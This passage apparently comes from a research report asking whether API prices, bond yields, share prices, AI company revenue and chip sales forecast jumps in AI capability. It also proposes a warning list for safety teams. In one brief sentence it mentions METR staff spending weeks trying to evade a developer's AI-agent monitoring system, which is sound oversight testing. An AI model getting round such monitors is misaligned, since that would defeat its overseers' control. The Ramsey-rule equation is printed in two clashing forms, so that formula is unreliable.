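The steps appear a few weeks after the releases because Zhu's data often first include a model in the month after its launch. February is the least clear case because eight of its fifteen new entries were older models that the archive had not captured before. Excluding the other seven, which were new releases, removes 57% of February's fall, while excluding September's new releases removes all of that month's fall.

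In each case the cheaper models arrived with a recent advance or soon after it. DeepSeek-R1 applied reasoning training, which OpenAI had already shown to work in o1, and the small GPT-5 models came out alongside the full one. The index is therefore a coincident or lagging signal, because it falls when developers turn an advance into cheaper products.

The index then stopped falling. Its monthly changes from January to July 2026 add up to a rise of 0.05 (interval −0.19 to +0.28). Over the same months, the frontier ECI score rose by about 7 points and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. No quarter counts as a jump, so this would not count as a miss under the common rule, but a safety team that took steady prices as a sign of steady capability would have been wrong. Chip rents also rose and may have discouraged developers from lowering prices, although Zhu does not test this.

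The index begins after both jumps of 2024, so the common scoring rule can't be applied to it properly. If the three big steps count as warnings, two of them were correct, compared with a base rate of two in four for the quarters of 2025. Both correct warnings depend on the doubtful jump of Q4 2025. Nobody could have used them at the time, because Zhu published the study in November 2026.

A version of the index with shorter windows fell by 0.31 a year from July 2024 to July 2026, more slowly than the main index has fallen since January 2025. This suggests that prices at constant ability fell little, if at all, in the second half of 2024, when the frontier made its largest gains. The evidence is weak because the two versions use different windows and the longer one's interval includes zero.

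Changes in the data can also look like price cuts. Zhu's first version reported a fall of 0.73 a year because it included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Nearly all the listings changed that month, but the median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both July and August. A forecaster watching the index would have seen a steep fall caused by the switch in sources.

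### Why other estimates are much higher

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the company CatalystNeuro, puts the fall over the previous year at about 30-fold and describes it as accelerating. Zhu's index was flat during those months.

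| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Average price per token at constant ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run on the best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Lowest cost of reaching a benchmark score | Since 2023 | 13-fold |
| CatalystNeuro | Cost per task at a given level of ability | Year to August 2026 | About 30-fold |

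Much of the difference comes from which models each study includes. Zhu's index gives every listing the same weight, even if it is poor value and hardly anyone uses it. Gundlach and colleagues leave out models that cost more and score worse than an earlier one. When they include those models, the annual price decline on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, shrinks from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold.

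Among the 56 models for which Zhu has 2025 usage data, prices fell about 7-fold at constant ability, or about 21-fold when the most used models count for more. These rough estimates suggest that customers who switched models often saw prices fall much faster than the headline index did.

The choice of models doesn't explain everything, because even the lowest price per token in Zhu's data fell only about 2.3-fold a year among models above the 75th percentile of capability in January 2025. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same result, as in the FrontierMath example. Using fewer tokens lowers the cost of a task but not the price per token. Developers may tune small models for popular tests, so the cost of a particular score could fall faster than the cost of general ability.

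Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but the results were too uncertain to show whether it rose or fell. Zhu had only a single measurement of how many tokens each model uses, taken in the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they can't confirm or contradict the 13-fold estimate.

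The cost of an ability also falls faster when the ability is new. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66% a quarter at first, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found a 31-fold annual fall for the highest group of GPQA Diamond scores and only a 1.7-fold fall for the lowest. A study that focuses on recent abilities will therefore find much faster falls than one that includes older abilities.

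### Individual price changes and the next frontier model

An index might hide a single revealing price cut, so it helps to look at the best-known cuts individually. In May 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model at a very low price, and larger Chinese companies responded within about two weeks. Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two models free. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80%, from $10 to $2 per million input tokens. In November 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens, a third of the price of Opus 4.1.

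The table shows the number of days from each price change to the nearest models that set a frontier record. It includes one price increase because that increase came with the model family that completed the Q4 2025 jump.

| Price change | Date | Days since the last record | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 launches at a low price | 7 May 2024 | 28 (GPT-4 Turbo) | 6 (GPT-4o) |
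| Alibaba and Baidu cut prices | 21 May 2024 | 8 (GPT-4o) | 30 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| OpenAI cuts o3 by 80% | 10 June 2025 | 0 (o3-pro) | 58 (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic launches Opus 4.5 at a third of the old price | 24 November 2025 | 6 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 17 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| OpenAI prices GPT-5.2 40% above GPT-5.1 | 11 December 2025 | 0 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 56 (GPT-5.3 Codex) |

The four cuts gave hardly more warning of a new record than dates picked at random. They came an average of 28 days before the next record, compared with an average wait of 32 days from a random day between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5. The random wait is short because new records are frequent. The Decoder counts 17 changes of leader from Claude 3 Opus onwards, and on 87% of the days between those two releases, the next record was no more than 60 days away.

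The same cuts came an average of 10 or 11 days after the last record. That fits the pattern in Zhu's index, where prices fall after an advance. But four hand-picked cuts can't establish that pattern, and two of them belong to the same price war.

Under the common rule, the Chinese price war and the o3 cut would count as correct warnings, because a jump followed each within two quarters. The Opus 4.5 cut would be a false alarm. Two correct out of three is better than the base rate of 5 in 12, but three random warnings would do at least as well 36% of the time. The Chinese price war is also weak evidence, because OpenAI made the jumps of late 2024 and had no part in the price war.

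Zhu's price index for unchanged models fell by only 0.3% from January to July 2026, so price changes to existing models either were rare or almost cancelled out. New models reduced the cost of a given ability much more. GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI released on 9 July, matched a 75% score on GPQA Diamond for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye report that the same score had cost about $0.30 with an OpenAI reasoning model released on 31 January 2025. They call that model o3, but Epoch AI's data list that release date for o3-mini.

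### What the cuts reveal about developers' motives

**Efficiency.** OpenAI attributed the o3 cut to better software for running the model, and said the model itself was unchanged. This is plausible because efficiency has lowered costs across the market. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods reduced the cost of achieving a given score about threefold a year. They looked only at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware.

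Of the reasons for cutting prices, efficiency is also the most likely to affect capability. Reasoning training requires a model to produce huge numbers of attempted answers, so a developer that can run its models more cheaply can afford more training. If its costs fell by 80%, the same money would buy five times as many attempts. But a posted price doesn't show whether the developer's costs fell or only its profit margin, and a developer could use the savings for years before lowering its prices.

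**Competition.** The Chinese price war fits this explanation best, since several companies cut their prices within days of each other and none of them set a frontier record afterwards. Competition seems to have lowered prices elsewhere too. Gundlach and colleagues found that, on a set of competition mathematics problems, prices fell 12-fold a year across all best-value models but only 4.7-fold a year across open-weight ones. Many companies can offer the same open-weight model, so its price should already be close to the cost of running it. Shrinking margins on the other models probably explain part of the difference, although both estimates have wide intervals.

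Anthropic's price for Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. The model launched six days after Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, and Opus 4.5 scored three points lower, so Anthropic had reason to compete on price. But the new model may also have been cheaper to run, and six days is little time to plan a launch price.

**Clearing the way for a successor.** This motive is very unlikely to be common, because developers would then regularly cut the price of an old model shortly before replacing it, and Gundlach and colleagues' data contain only one price change. The o3 cut is the best candidate, because GPT-5 followed 58 days later. But OpenAI released o3-pro, a more expensive version of o3, on the same day as the cut, and its own explanation accounts for the cut without mentioning GPT-5.

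The lower price of Opus 4.5 didn't forecast the model, because the two arrived together. Anthropic's next record came 197 days later, with Fable 5. OpenAI's higher price for GPT-5.2 also counts against a simple link between lower prices and coming advances. Developers can charge more for a better model, and it often costs more to run. On the benchmarks that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year.

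### Prices as a forecast of spread

Falling prices are a much better guide to how soon an existing ability will become cheap. Suppose a task costs $100 when a model can first do it. If costs fall at the average rate that Roodman and Bye report, a year later it will cost about $8. If they keep falling at the faster rate for new abilities, it will cost a little over $1.

Gundlach and colleagues report that, on the mathematics problems, a model that cost $0.10 to run on the test scored about the same as a $1.00 model had three months earlier. Many more people may therefore be able to afford an ability within a few months of its release, even if only well-funded users can afford it at first.

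Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics but 7- to 10-fold in games. None of their five benchmarks tests biological work or attacks on computer networks, so these rates are only a rough guide to how soon dangerous abilities will become cheap.

Lower prices also let people run more copies of a model. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. CatalystNeuro argues that total spending on AI will rise as each task gets cheaper. As prices fall, someone who could afford only one attempt at a difficult task might be able to afford thousands, which would be enough for a model to complete some tasks it usually fails.

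A low price does not guarantee access, because a developer can refuse customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or block dangerous requests. These controls are much less effective once people can run a similar model on their own computers. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card lag frontier models by a year or less.

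If that delay also applied to cyber ability, a model comparable to Mythos Preview could run on home computers by about April 2027. The one-year estimate comes from tests of general knowledge, reasoning and user preference, so the delay for finding and exploiting software flaws could be longer or shorter.

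## Bond yields, share prices and AI company revenue

Bond and share prices come from the trades of many investors, whereas a few developers set API prices. Someone who expects AI to change the economy can profit by trading before others do, and the trade moves the price. Market prices therefore combine what many informed people expect. They help a safety team only if investors' reactions to a coming jump move prices in a recognisable direction.

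### Why rapid growth should raise interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) recommend watching the long-term real interest rate, the yearly return on a long loan after inflation. In the US, analysts can calculate it from the prices of TIPS, government bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

Their argument starts with saving. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have hardly any. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest. The prospect of very fast growth and the prospect of human extinction should therefore both raise real rates. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

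r = ρ + g/σ

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how reluctant people are to move consumption between years. A risk of extinction increases ρ. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%.

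Nothing like that has happened. In March 2026, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but not unusual historically (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). He added that AI companies' borrowing for data centres is probably raising rates too, so a higher rate may not mean that investors expect faster growth.

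Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, concluding that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. But long-term rates would also stay fairly low if investors thought transformative AI was possible but unlikely. A safe bond is most valuable in futures where people stay relatively poor, so those futures largely determine its price. If investors saw a 10% chance that 30% growth would start now and last for 30 years, and otherwise expected 1% growth, the same values of σ and ρ would give a 30-year real rate only about 0.35 percentage points higher than if they were certain of 1%. A 50% chance would add about 2.4 points.

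The level of interest rates is therefore a very coarse measure. A gain of 5 ECI points in one quarter would hardly change anyone's estimate of growth over 30 years, so any effect is more likely to appear as a small change in rates around a model's release.

### Yields around 30 release dates

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such changes in US government bond yields. A yield is the yearly return to someone who buys a bond at today's price, so it falls when the price rises. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released a major model.

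Andrews and Farboodi ran an event study, tracking the daily change in yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, about six weeks on either side. Unrelated news should mostly cancel out over many releases. Because many of the periods overlap, they used a regression that treats each day's change as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases. They then added up the daily effects to get the total movement around a typical release.

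Yields on some bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers ran a permutation test, repeating the calculation on 5,000 sets of random dates with the same number in each year as the real releases. A second test kept the real release dates but shifted the yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. This test accounts for the possibility that one developer's release prompts another's, but it needs later yield data, so it excludes releases after early July 2025.

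Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases using forecasts of when the first general AI system will appear, taken from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The median forecast moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The table shows how often chance alone would produce movements in bond yields as large as those observed, after a correction for testing many bonds at once.

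| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with earlier forecasts | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with later forecasts | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The fall is concentrated around the releases that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. No single release explains it, but the result loses statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of releases are left out. The result is fairly good evidence that bond investors respond to something about AI, but much weaker evidence that their response could give advance warning of jumps in AI capability.

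### Whether anyone could have used the fall in time

Yields seem to start falling 10 to 15 trading days before a release. Andrews and Farboodi think this may be because some outsiders had early access. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did, and the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes tested o1 before its release. A few testers seem unlikely to move one of the world's largest markets on their own, but rumours could reach many more investors.

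The fall would have been very difficult to use as a warning. It became clear only after the researchers had lined up 30 releases by date and averaged them, and a forecaster doesn't know the date of the next release. In the strongest results, the average fall is roughly three times its likely random error. Averaging over 30 releases cuts random error to less than a fifth of what it is for one release, so around a single release the fall would be only about half as large as the ordinary random movement in yields over the same weeks.

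The Metaculus split would not have helped, because it compares forecasts from 15 trading days before a release with those from 15 trading days after it. Nobody could have known which group a release belonged to until three weeks after the model came out.

Releases are also much more common than jumps. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fall in 2025, and all but about two weeks of that year's trading days were within 15 trading days of at least one of them. A warning that a major release was near would almost always have been right that year, regardless of how bond yields moved. The list also omits the full version of o1, released in December 2024, which completed the second of the three jumps.

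The common scoring rule can't be applied fairly to bond yields, because someone would have to choose in advance whether a rise or a fall counts as a warning. Chow and colleagues' theory predicts a rise, while Andrews and Farboodi found a fall.

### Why yields might fall on good news

Under a simple version of the standard theory, the fall means that each release made investors expect slightly slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance. If growth expectations explain the whole fall, the average release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. That is implausibly large, because most of the releases seemed to be good news about AI.

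Reduced fear of extinction can't be the whole explanation either. Extinction would make ordinary bonds and TIPS equally worthless, so a change in its probability should not affect the ratio between their prices, but that ratio did change for longer bonds.

Yields could also fall for other reasons, even when investors expect faster growth. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) models an economy in which AI mostly enriches people who own risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may gain much less, or may fear for their wages, so they save more. In this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss a simpler possibility, that AI makes wealthy people richer and they save much of the gain in bonds.

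Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth makes US government debt safer because it raises tax revenue much more than public spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt. Yields would fall by about 0.7 points if markets fully took this into account. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the price of insurance against a US default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt was safer.

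The results also depend on which models are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) compares 24 closed models with 23 open-weight ones. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 after it, 30-year yields fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points for closed models but rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points for open ones. Across all 47 models, the change was close to zero.

Björkegren found no meaningful difference in how yields moved by a model's quality, its distance from the frontier, or the direction of the Metaculus forecast. If bond investors were reacting to capability, yields should have moved more for better models. The Metaculus result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's, though the two studies cover different releases. The results may differ because investors care more about who will profit from a model than about what it can do, or because the two groups of release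 dates coincided with different economic news. Either way, a forecaster can't tell from the direction of a yield move whether AI has advanced.

### Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek-R1

Share prices are even harder to interpret. As Chow and colleagues point out, faster growth raises companies' future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. Shares would also become worthless if humanity went extinct.

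The best-known market reaction to an AI model came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, which NBC DFW reported as the largest drop ever for a US company. Investors were reacting to R1, a model DeepSeek had released a week earlier. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview.

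Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, attributes the delay to the time it took for outside analyses and figures on R1's use to spread. Investors' doubts about demand for chips came partly from even older news, the reported training cost of about $5.6 million for R1's base model, V3. DeepSeek had released V3 a month before share prices fell.

The fall in Nvidia's share price was therefore a lagging signal of R1, which was itself catching up with o1. No jump in AI capability followed in the next two quarters. The fall would also have misled anyone who expected AI progress to lift AI shares, because R1 seemed to threaten chip sales.

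This is only one case, and investors may follow OpenAI more closely than they followed a little-known Chinese company. In July 2026, shares reacted almost immediately when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Shares in Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, fell 35% over the period Taboga examined, while Nvidia's fell 4.6%. Other news, including renewed fighting between the US and Iran, makes the model's effect hard to isolate. Even a fast reaction gives no advance warning, because it comes after the model's release.

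Averages over many releases are little more encouraging. Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic movement in Nvidia's shares or the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, ranked shares by how closely they had moved with growth in AI use. Around frontier releases, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on returns reduced the gap to 0.9%, which was only weakly significant. The most exposed shares also did better in weeks without a frontier release, so a strong week for them doesn't imply that a new model is coming.

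### Whether revenue lags one jump and leads the next

A better model might attract customers whose payments fund the compute for the next one. Revenue would then rise after the first jump in capability and before the second.

Anthropic's figures fit the first half of this account. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12) grew by about 26% a month in the first seven months of 2025, from $1 billion to $5 billion. Growth then slowed to roughly 12% a month for the rest of the year. In the first quarter of 2026, growth reached almost 50% a month, as annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

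As with ChatGPT, that surge followed an advance in capability. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had just raised the best METR time horizon to almost five hours. Opus 4.5 never led the ECI, but customers of coding agents pay for the ability to complete longer tasks.

Revenue is a poor guide to which developer is ahead. OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026, or $24 billion a year, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue was already higher by the end of that month, even though OpenAI was in the middle of its run of ECI records. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the companies may count sales through cloud partners differently. OpenAI has also published too few dated figures for a quarterly test.

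The second half of the account, that revenue pays for compute, became plausible for Anthropic only recently. In 2025 its operating loss was over $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, so revenue covered little more than a third of its costs and investors had to fund most of the rest. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

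Investors still supplied far more money than customers did. Anthropic's funding rounds of February and May 2026 came to $95 billion, almost six times its revenue for the half-year. Private investors may also see unreleased results, so a valuation that rose much faster than revenue could reveal inside knowledge. Peterson's figures show the opposite:

| Funding round | Annualised revenue | Valuation | Valuation divided by revenue |
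|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Over $5 billion (August) | $183 billion | Under 37 |
| February 2026 | $14 billion | $380 billion | 27 |
| May 2026 | Over $47 billion | $965 billion | Under 21 |

The ratio would tend to fall anyway as a company grows, so this doesn't prove investors knew nothing. But valuations depend mostly on the distant future. In Peterson's main calculation, about three-quarters of Anthropic's value comes from cash it would earn more than ten years from now. A jump in AI capability a few months away would affect the price only if it changed what investors expected in the long term.

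Revenue can also encourage a developer to order compute that it can't yet pay for. Peterson cites reports that Anthropic has at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, and that it can't cancel or reduce about 80% of them. These commitments are a more direct sign of future compute than revenue is, but they cover too many years to show when a jump in capability will happen.

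Chip orders funded by the revenue surge of early 2026 could not have produced Mythos Preview in April or Claude Fable 5 in June, because new orders take about nine months to two years to result in a model. Renting a finished site such as Colossus 1 is faster, but Anthropic made that deal too late to explain Mythos Preview.

If the revenue surge leads to a jump through new chips, the jump should come between the end of 2026 and early 2028. A jump in that period would be weak evidence that revenue had predicted it, because the period is longer than a year and, in the past record, nine out of ten quarters were followed by a jump within a year.

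## Building a warning list for safety planning

A window from the end of 2026 to early 2028 is too wide for a safety team to choose which month to run its tests, but the team could use it when making a decision that takes a year to carry out. A warning is useful only if it arrives early enough to act on and the likely benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks.

### Decisions and the notice they need

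| Decision | Notice needed | Economic signals that could come early enough |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit evaluators or build secure facilities | A year or more | Chip sales, capital spending, construction |
| Schedule tests and prepare safeguards | Weeks to months | A developer's new capacity, hiring, chip rents |
| Restrict a release | Days | None |

Decisions that take the longest to carry out depend least on a signal. In the one-year test, a jump followed nine quarters out of ten, so a team that needs a year to recruit evaluators should start regardless of chip sales. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar conclusion without looking at jumps. It lists technical expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems among the investments that are worthwhile whether transformative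 AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

Tests take weeks or months. In 2026, METR staff spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents, and a similar exercise at OpenAI took as long. A larger METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took eleven weeks and the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One quarter's notice would cover work like this, but probably not the negotiations over access that come before it.

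A developer can restrict a release within days, and economic figures don't show which ability makes a restriction necessary. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview because it already knew how well the model could attack software.

### When a signal is worth having

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss model to judge whether a forecast should change what someone does. Suppose preparing for a jump in AI capability costs C and prevents a loss of L if the jump comes. Preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a jump is higher than C/L.

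Jumps came in 3 of the 13 quarters, or 23%. Over the same number of quarters, a signal that gave a warning before two-thirds of jumps and one-third of the other quarters would give two correct warnings and, on average, 3.3 false ones. It would miss one jump and correctly give no warning before an average of 6.7 quarters without a jump.

chance of a jump after a warning = 2 / (2 + 3.3) = 37.5%

chance of a jump without a warning = 1 / (1 + 6.7) = 13%

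The signal changes the decision only if C/L is between 13% and 37.5%. The team should prepare every quarter if C/L is below that range and never prepare if it is above. The table shows the average cost per quarter when L is $100 million, including losses from jumps that catch the team unprepared.

| Cost of preparing | Best policy without the signal | Its average cost | Average cost of following the signal | Saving |
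|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | Always prepare | $5.0 million | $9.7 million | −$4.7 million |
| $15 million | Always prepare | $15.0 million | $13.8 million | $1.2 million |
| $23 million | Always prepare, just barely | $23.0 million | $17.1 million | $5.9 million |
| $30 million | Never prepare | $23.1 million | $20.0 million | $3.1 million |
| $50 million | Never prepare | $23.1 million | $28.2 million | −$5.1 million |

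Even in the best case, following the signal saves only a third of what a perfect forecast would. In the first row, following it is a mistake, because the team would not prepare in some quarters when preparing takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent.

Much safety work probably belongs in that first row. If a few million dollars of testing could prevent a catastrophe, C/L is tiny and no economic signal should affect the decision. Sarma and colleagues caution that this reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution, since someone can always point to a catastrophe that might happen. They add that the harms of excessive caution, such as research that nobody attempts, are hard to count. Leaving them out of the model makes C too small.

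The result also depends on a single jump. If the signal had caught one of the three jumps instead of two, the chance of a jump would be 23% with or without a warning, making the signal useless. Three jumps are too few to rule out a true hit rate that low.

If two independent signals of this quality both gave a warning in the same quarter, the chance of a jump would rise to 55%. But chip sales and capital spending largely record the same purchases, so a team that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

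In the long window, a jump in AI capability followed 75% of the warnings from chip sales and 57% of the quarters without a warning. Even if these rates are accurate, the warnings would help only in deciding on precautions that cost between 57% and 75% of the loss they would prevent. The difference between the two rates could also easily be due to chance.

### The list for late 2026

The list below leaves out financial markets and company revenue because neither gave usable advance warning. The rule for chip sales is the common scoring rule, and the other rules are suggestions without a track record.

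| Signal, source and frequency | Latest reading | Warning rule | Possible lead time | Known failure | Decision it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip sales (Nvidia, quarterly) | $107.6 billion, up 21% on the quarter; warning given | Growth is faster than in the previous quarter | 4 to 6 quarters | No jump within two quarters of any scored warning | Next year's testing budget |
| Capital spending (company filings, quarterly) | Over $210 billion for four companies, up 22% on the quarter | The four companies' guidance for 2027 exceeds $1.25 trillion | 4 to 6 quarters | Grew steadily through quarters with and without jumps | Next year's testing budget |
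| One developer's new capacity (Epoch AI, irregular) | About 1 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI's Abilene site | The developer's compute is on course to double within a year | Months to 2 years | xAI's and Meta's build-ups set no frontier record | Which developers to arrange tests with |
| Chip rents (SemiAnalysis, hourly and monthly) | $2.82 an hour for an H100 in the composite index | On-demand chips are sold out for a month | Weeks | Rents fell throughout 2024 | When to reserve chips for testing |
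| Researchers' stated plans (their own posts, any day) | Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic in June | A researcher joins a leading developer and names a new method to work on | 14 months, in one case | About two senior moves a month, most with no known result | Which new tests to design |
| API prices (developers' price lists, any day) | $0.0004 a question for 75% on GPQA Diamond | A dangerous ability falls to a tenth of its first price | None for jumps; months for wider access | Prices fall after an advance, not before | When to prepare for cheap misuse |

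Capital spending forecasts for 2027 can sound like a surge even when they imply slower growth than the recent trend. Hyperscaler spending has grown by an average of 72% a year since 2023. Platformonomics considers it likely that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1 trillion in 2027, which would be 35% to 39% more than their 2026 guidance of $720–740 billion. TrendForce forecasts 60% growth for a wider group of nine companies. If the four companies' spending grew by 72% again, it would reach roughly $1.25 trillion, which is why the list uses that figure.

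The companies have not yet given spending figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Google also had $924 billion in purchase commitments at the end of September, though these cover several years and include energy. The first full guidance will probably come with the results published in early 2027, and a total near $1 trillion should not count as a warning.

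Current chip rental prices are just as easy to misread. The composite index was $2.82 in mid-November, the same as in January, just before on-demand H100s sold out. SemiAnalysis keeps the index stable by rejecting any source whose price moves implausibly far in one step and by blending in new survey results gradually. This is sensible for a reference price, but it makes the index a poor alarm because it can hide or delay signs of a sudden change.

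Chip rents have one direct use, because evaluators rent chips too. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, so a team that waited until Mythos Preview appeared to book them might have had no chips for its tests. A rule based on availability would have helped that team even if rents never forecast a jump.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a different early warning, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed regular reports on large models and large computing clusters, but President Trump revoked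 the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

A compute threshold has a big advantage over chip sales because it applies to a particular model at a particular developer, possibly before training has finished. But it measures only one cause of capability. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 and scored 12 points higher. DeepSeek's R1 came within three points of o1, although training its base model, V3, took only about a third of the compute set by the EU threshold. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token.

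Fixed thresholds also become outdated quickly. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, a threshold that only the largest run reaches today will be a twenty-fifth of the largest run's compute in two years. Every leading model will then pass it, so it will no longer distinguish unusual ones.

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more calculation. Because compute is a crude measure, it is better used to schedule tests than to trigger restrictions, since an unnecessary test does much less harm than an unnecessary restriction.

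### Capability tests and forecasting panels

Tests of a model's abilities are the most direct evidence for security decisions. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access before release. METR made a similar argument in January 2025, and in 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release.

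But tests often give little notice, and they become less precise as models improve. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) concluded that the forecast already looked much too conservative. But METR had too few hard tasks to measure the model precisely, and the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A safety team could not have told from that result whether the time horizon had barely risen or had risen more than tenfold.

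A forecasting panel can combine evidence that no single measure covers. In METR's pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress. The median estimates rose to 20.5% for the experts and 18% for the forecasters if they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. Assuming that AI beat people at day-long research tasks would hardly have changed either group's estimate, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

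The pilot shows that panels can improve a warning list by identifying the best tests to follow, which are those whose results would change informed people's minds. The groups also thought that faster growth in physical computing was unlikely and that improvements in post-training were the most likely source of acceleration. If they are right, chip sales are a poor indicator of the next acceleration.

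But forecasts may change only after insiders have had the evidence for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Several prominent forecasters revised their timelines after METR published a much higher estimate for Anthropic in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Quickly, There's No Time*).

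### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The study that changed those forecasts is so far the most detailed outside look at a developer's progress. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

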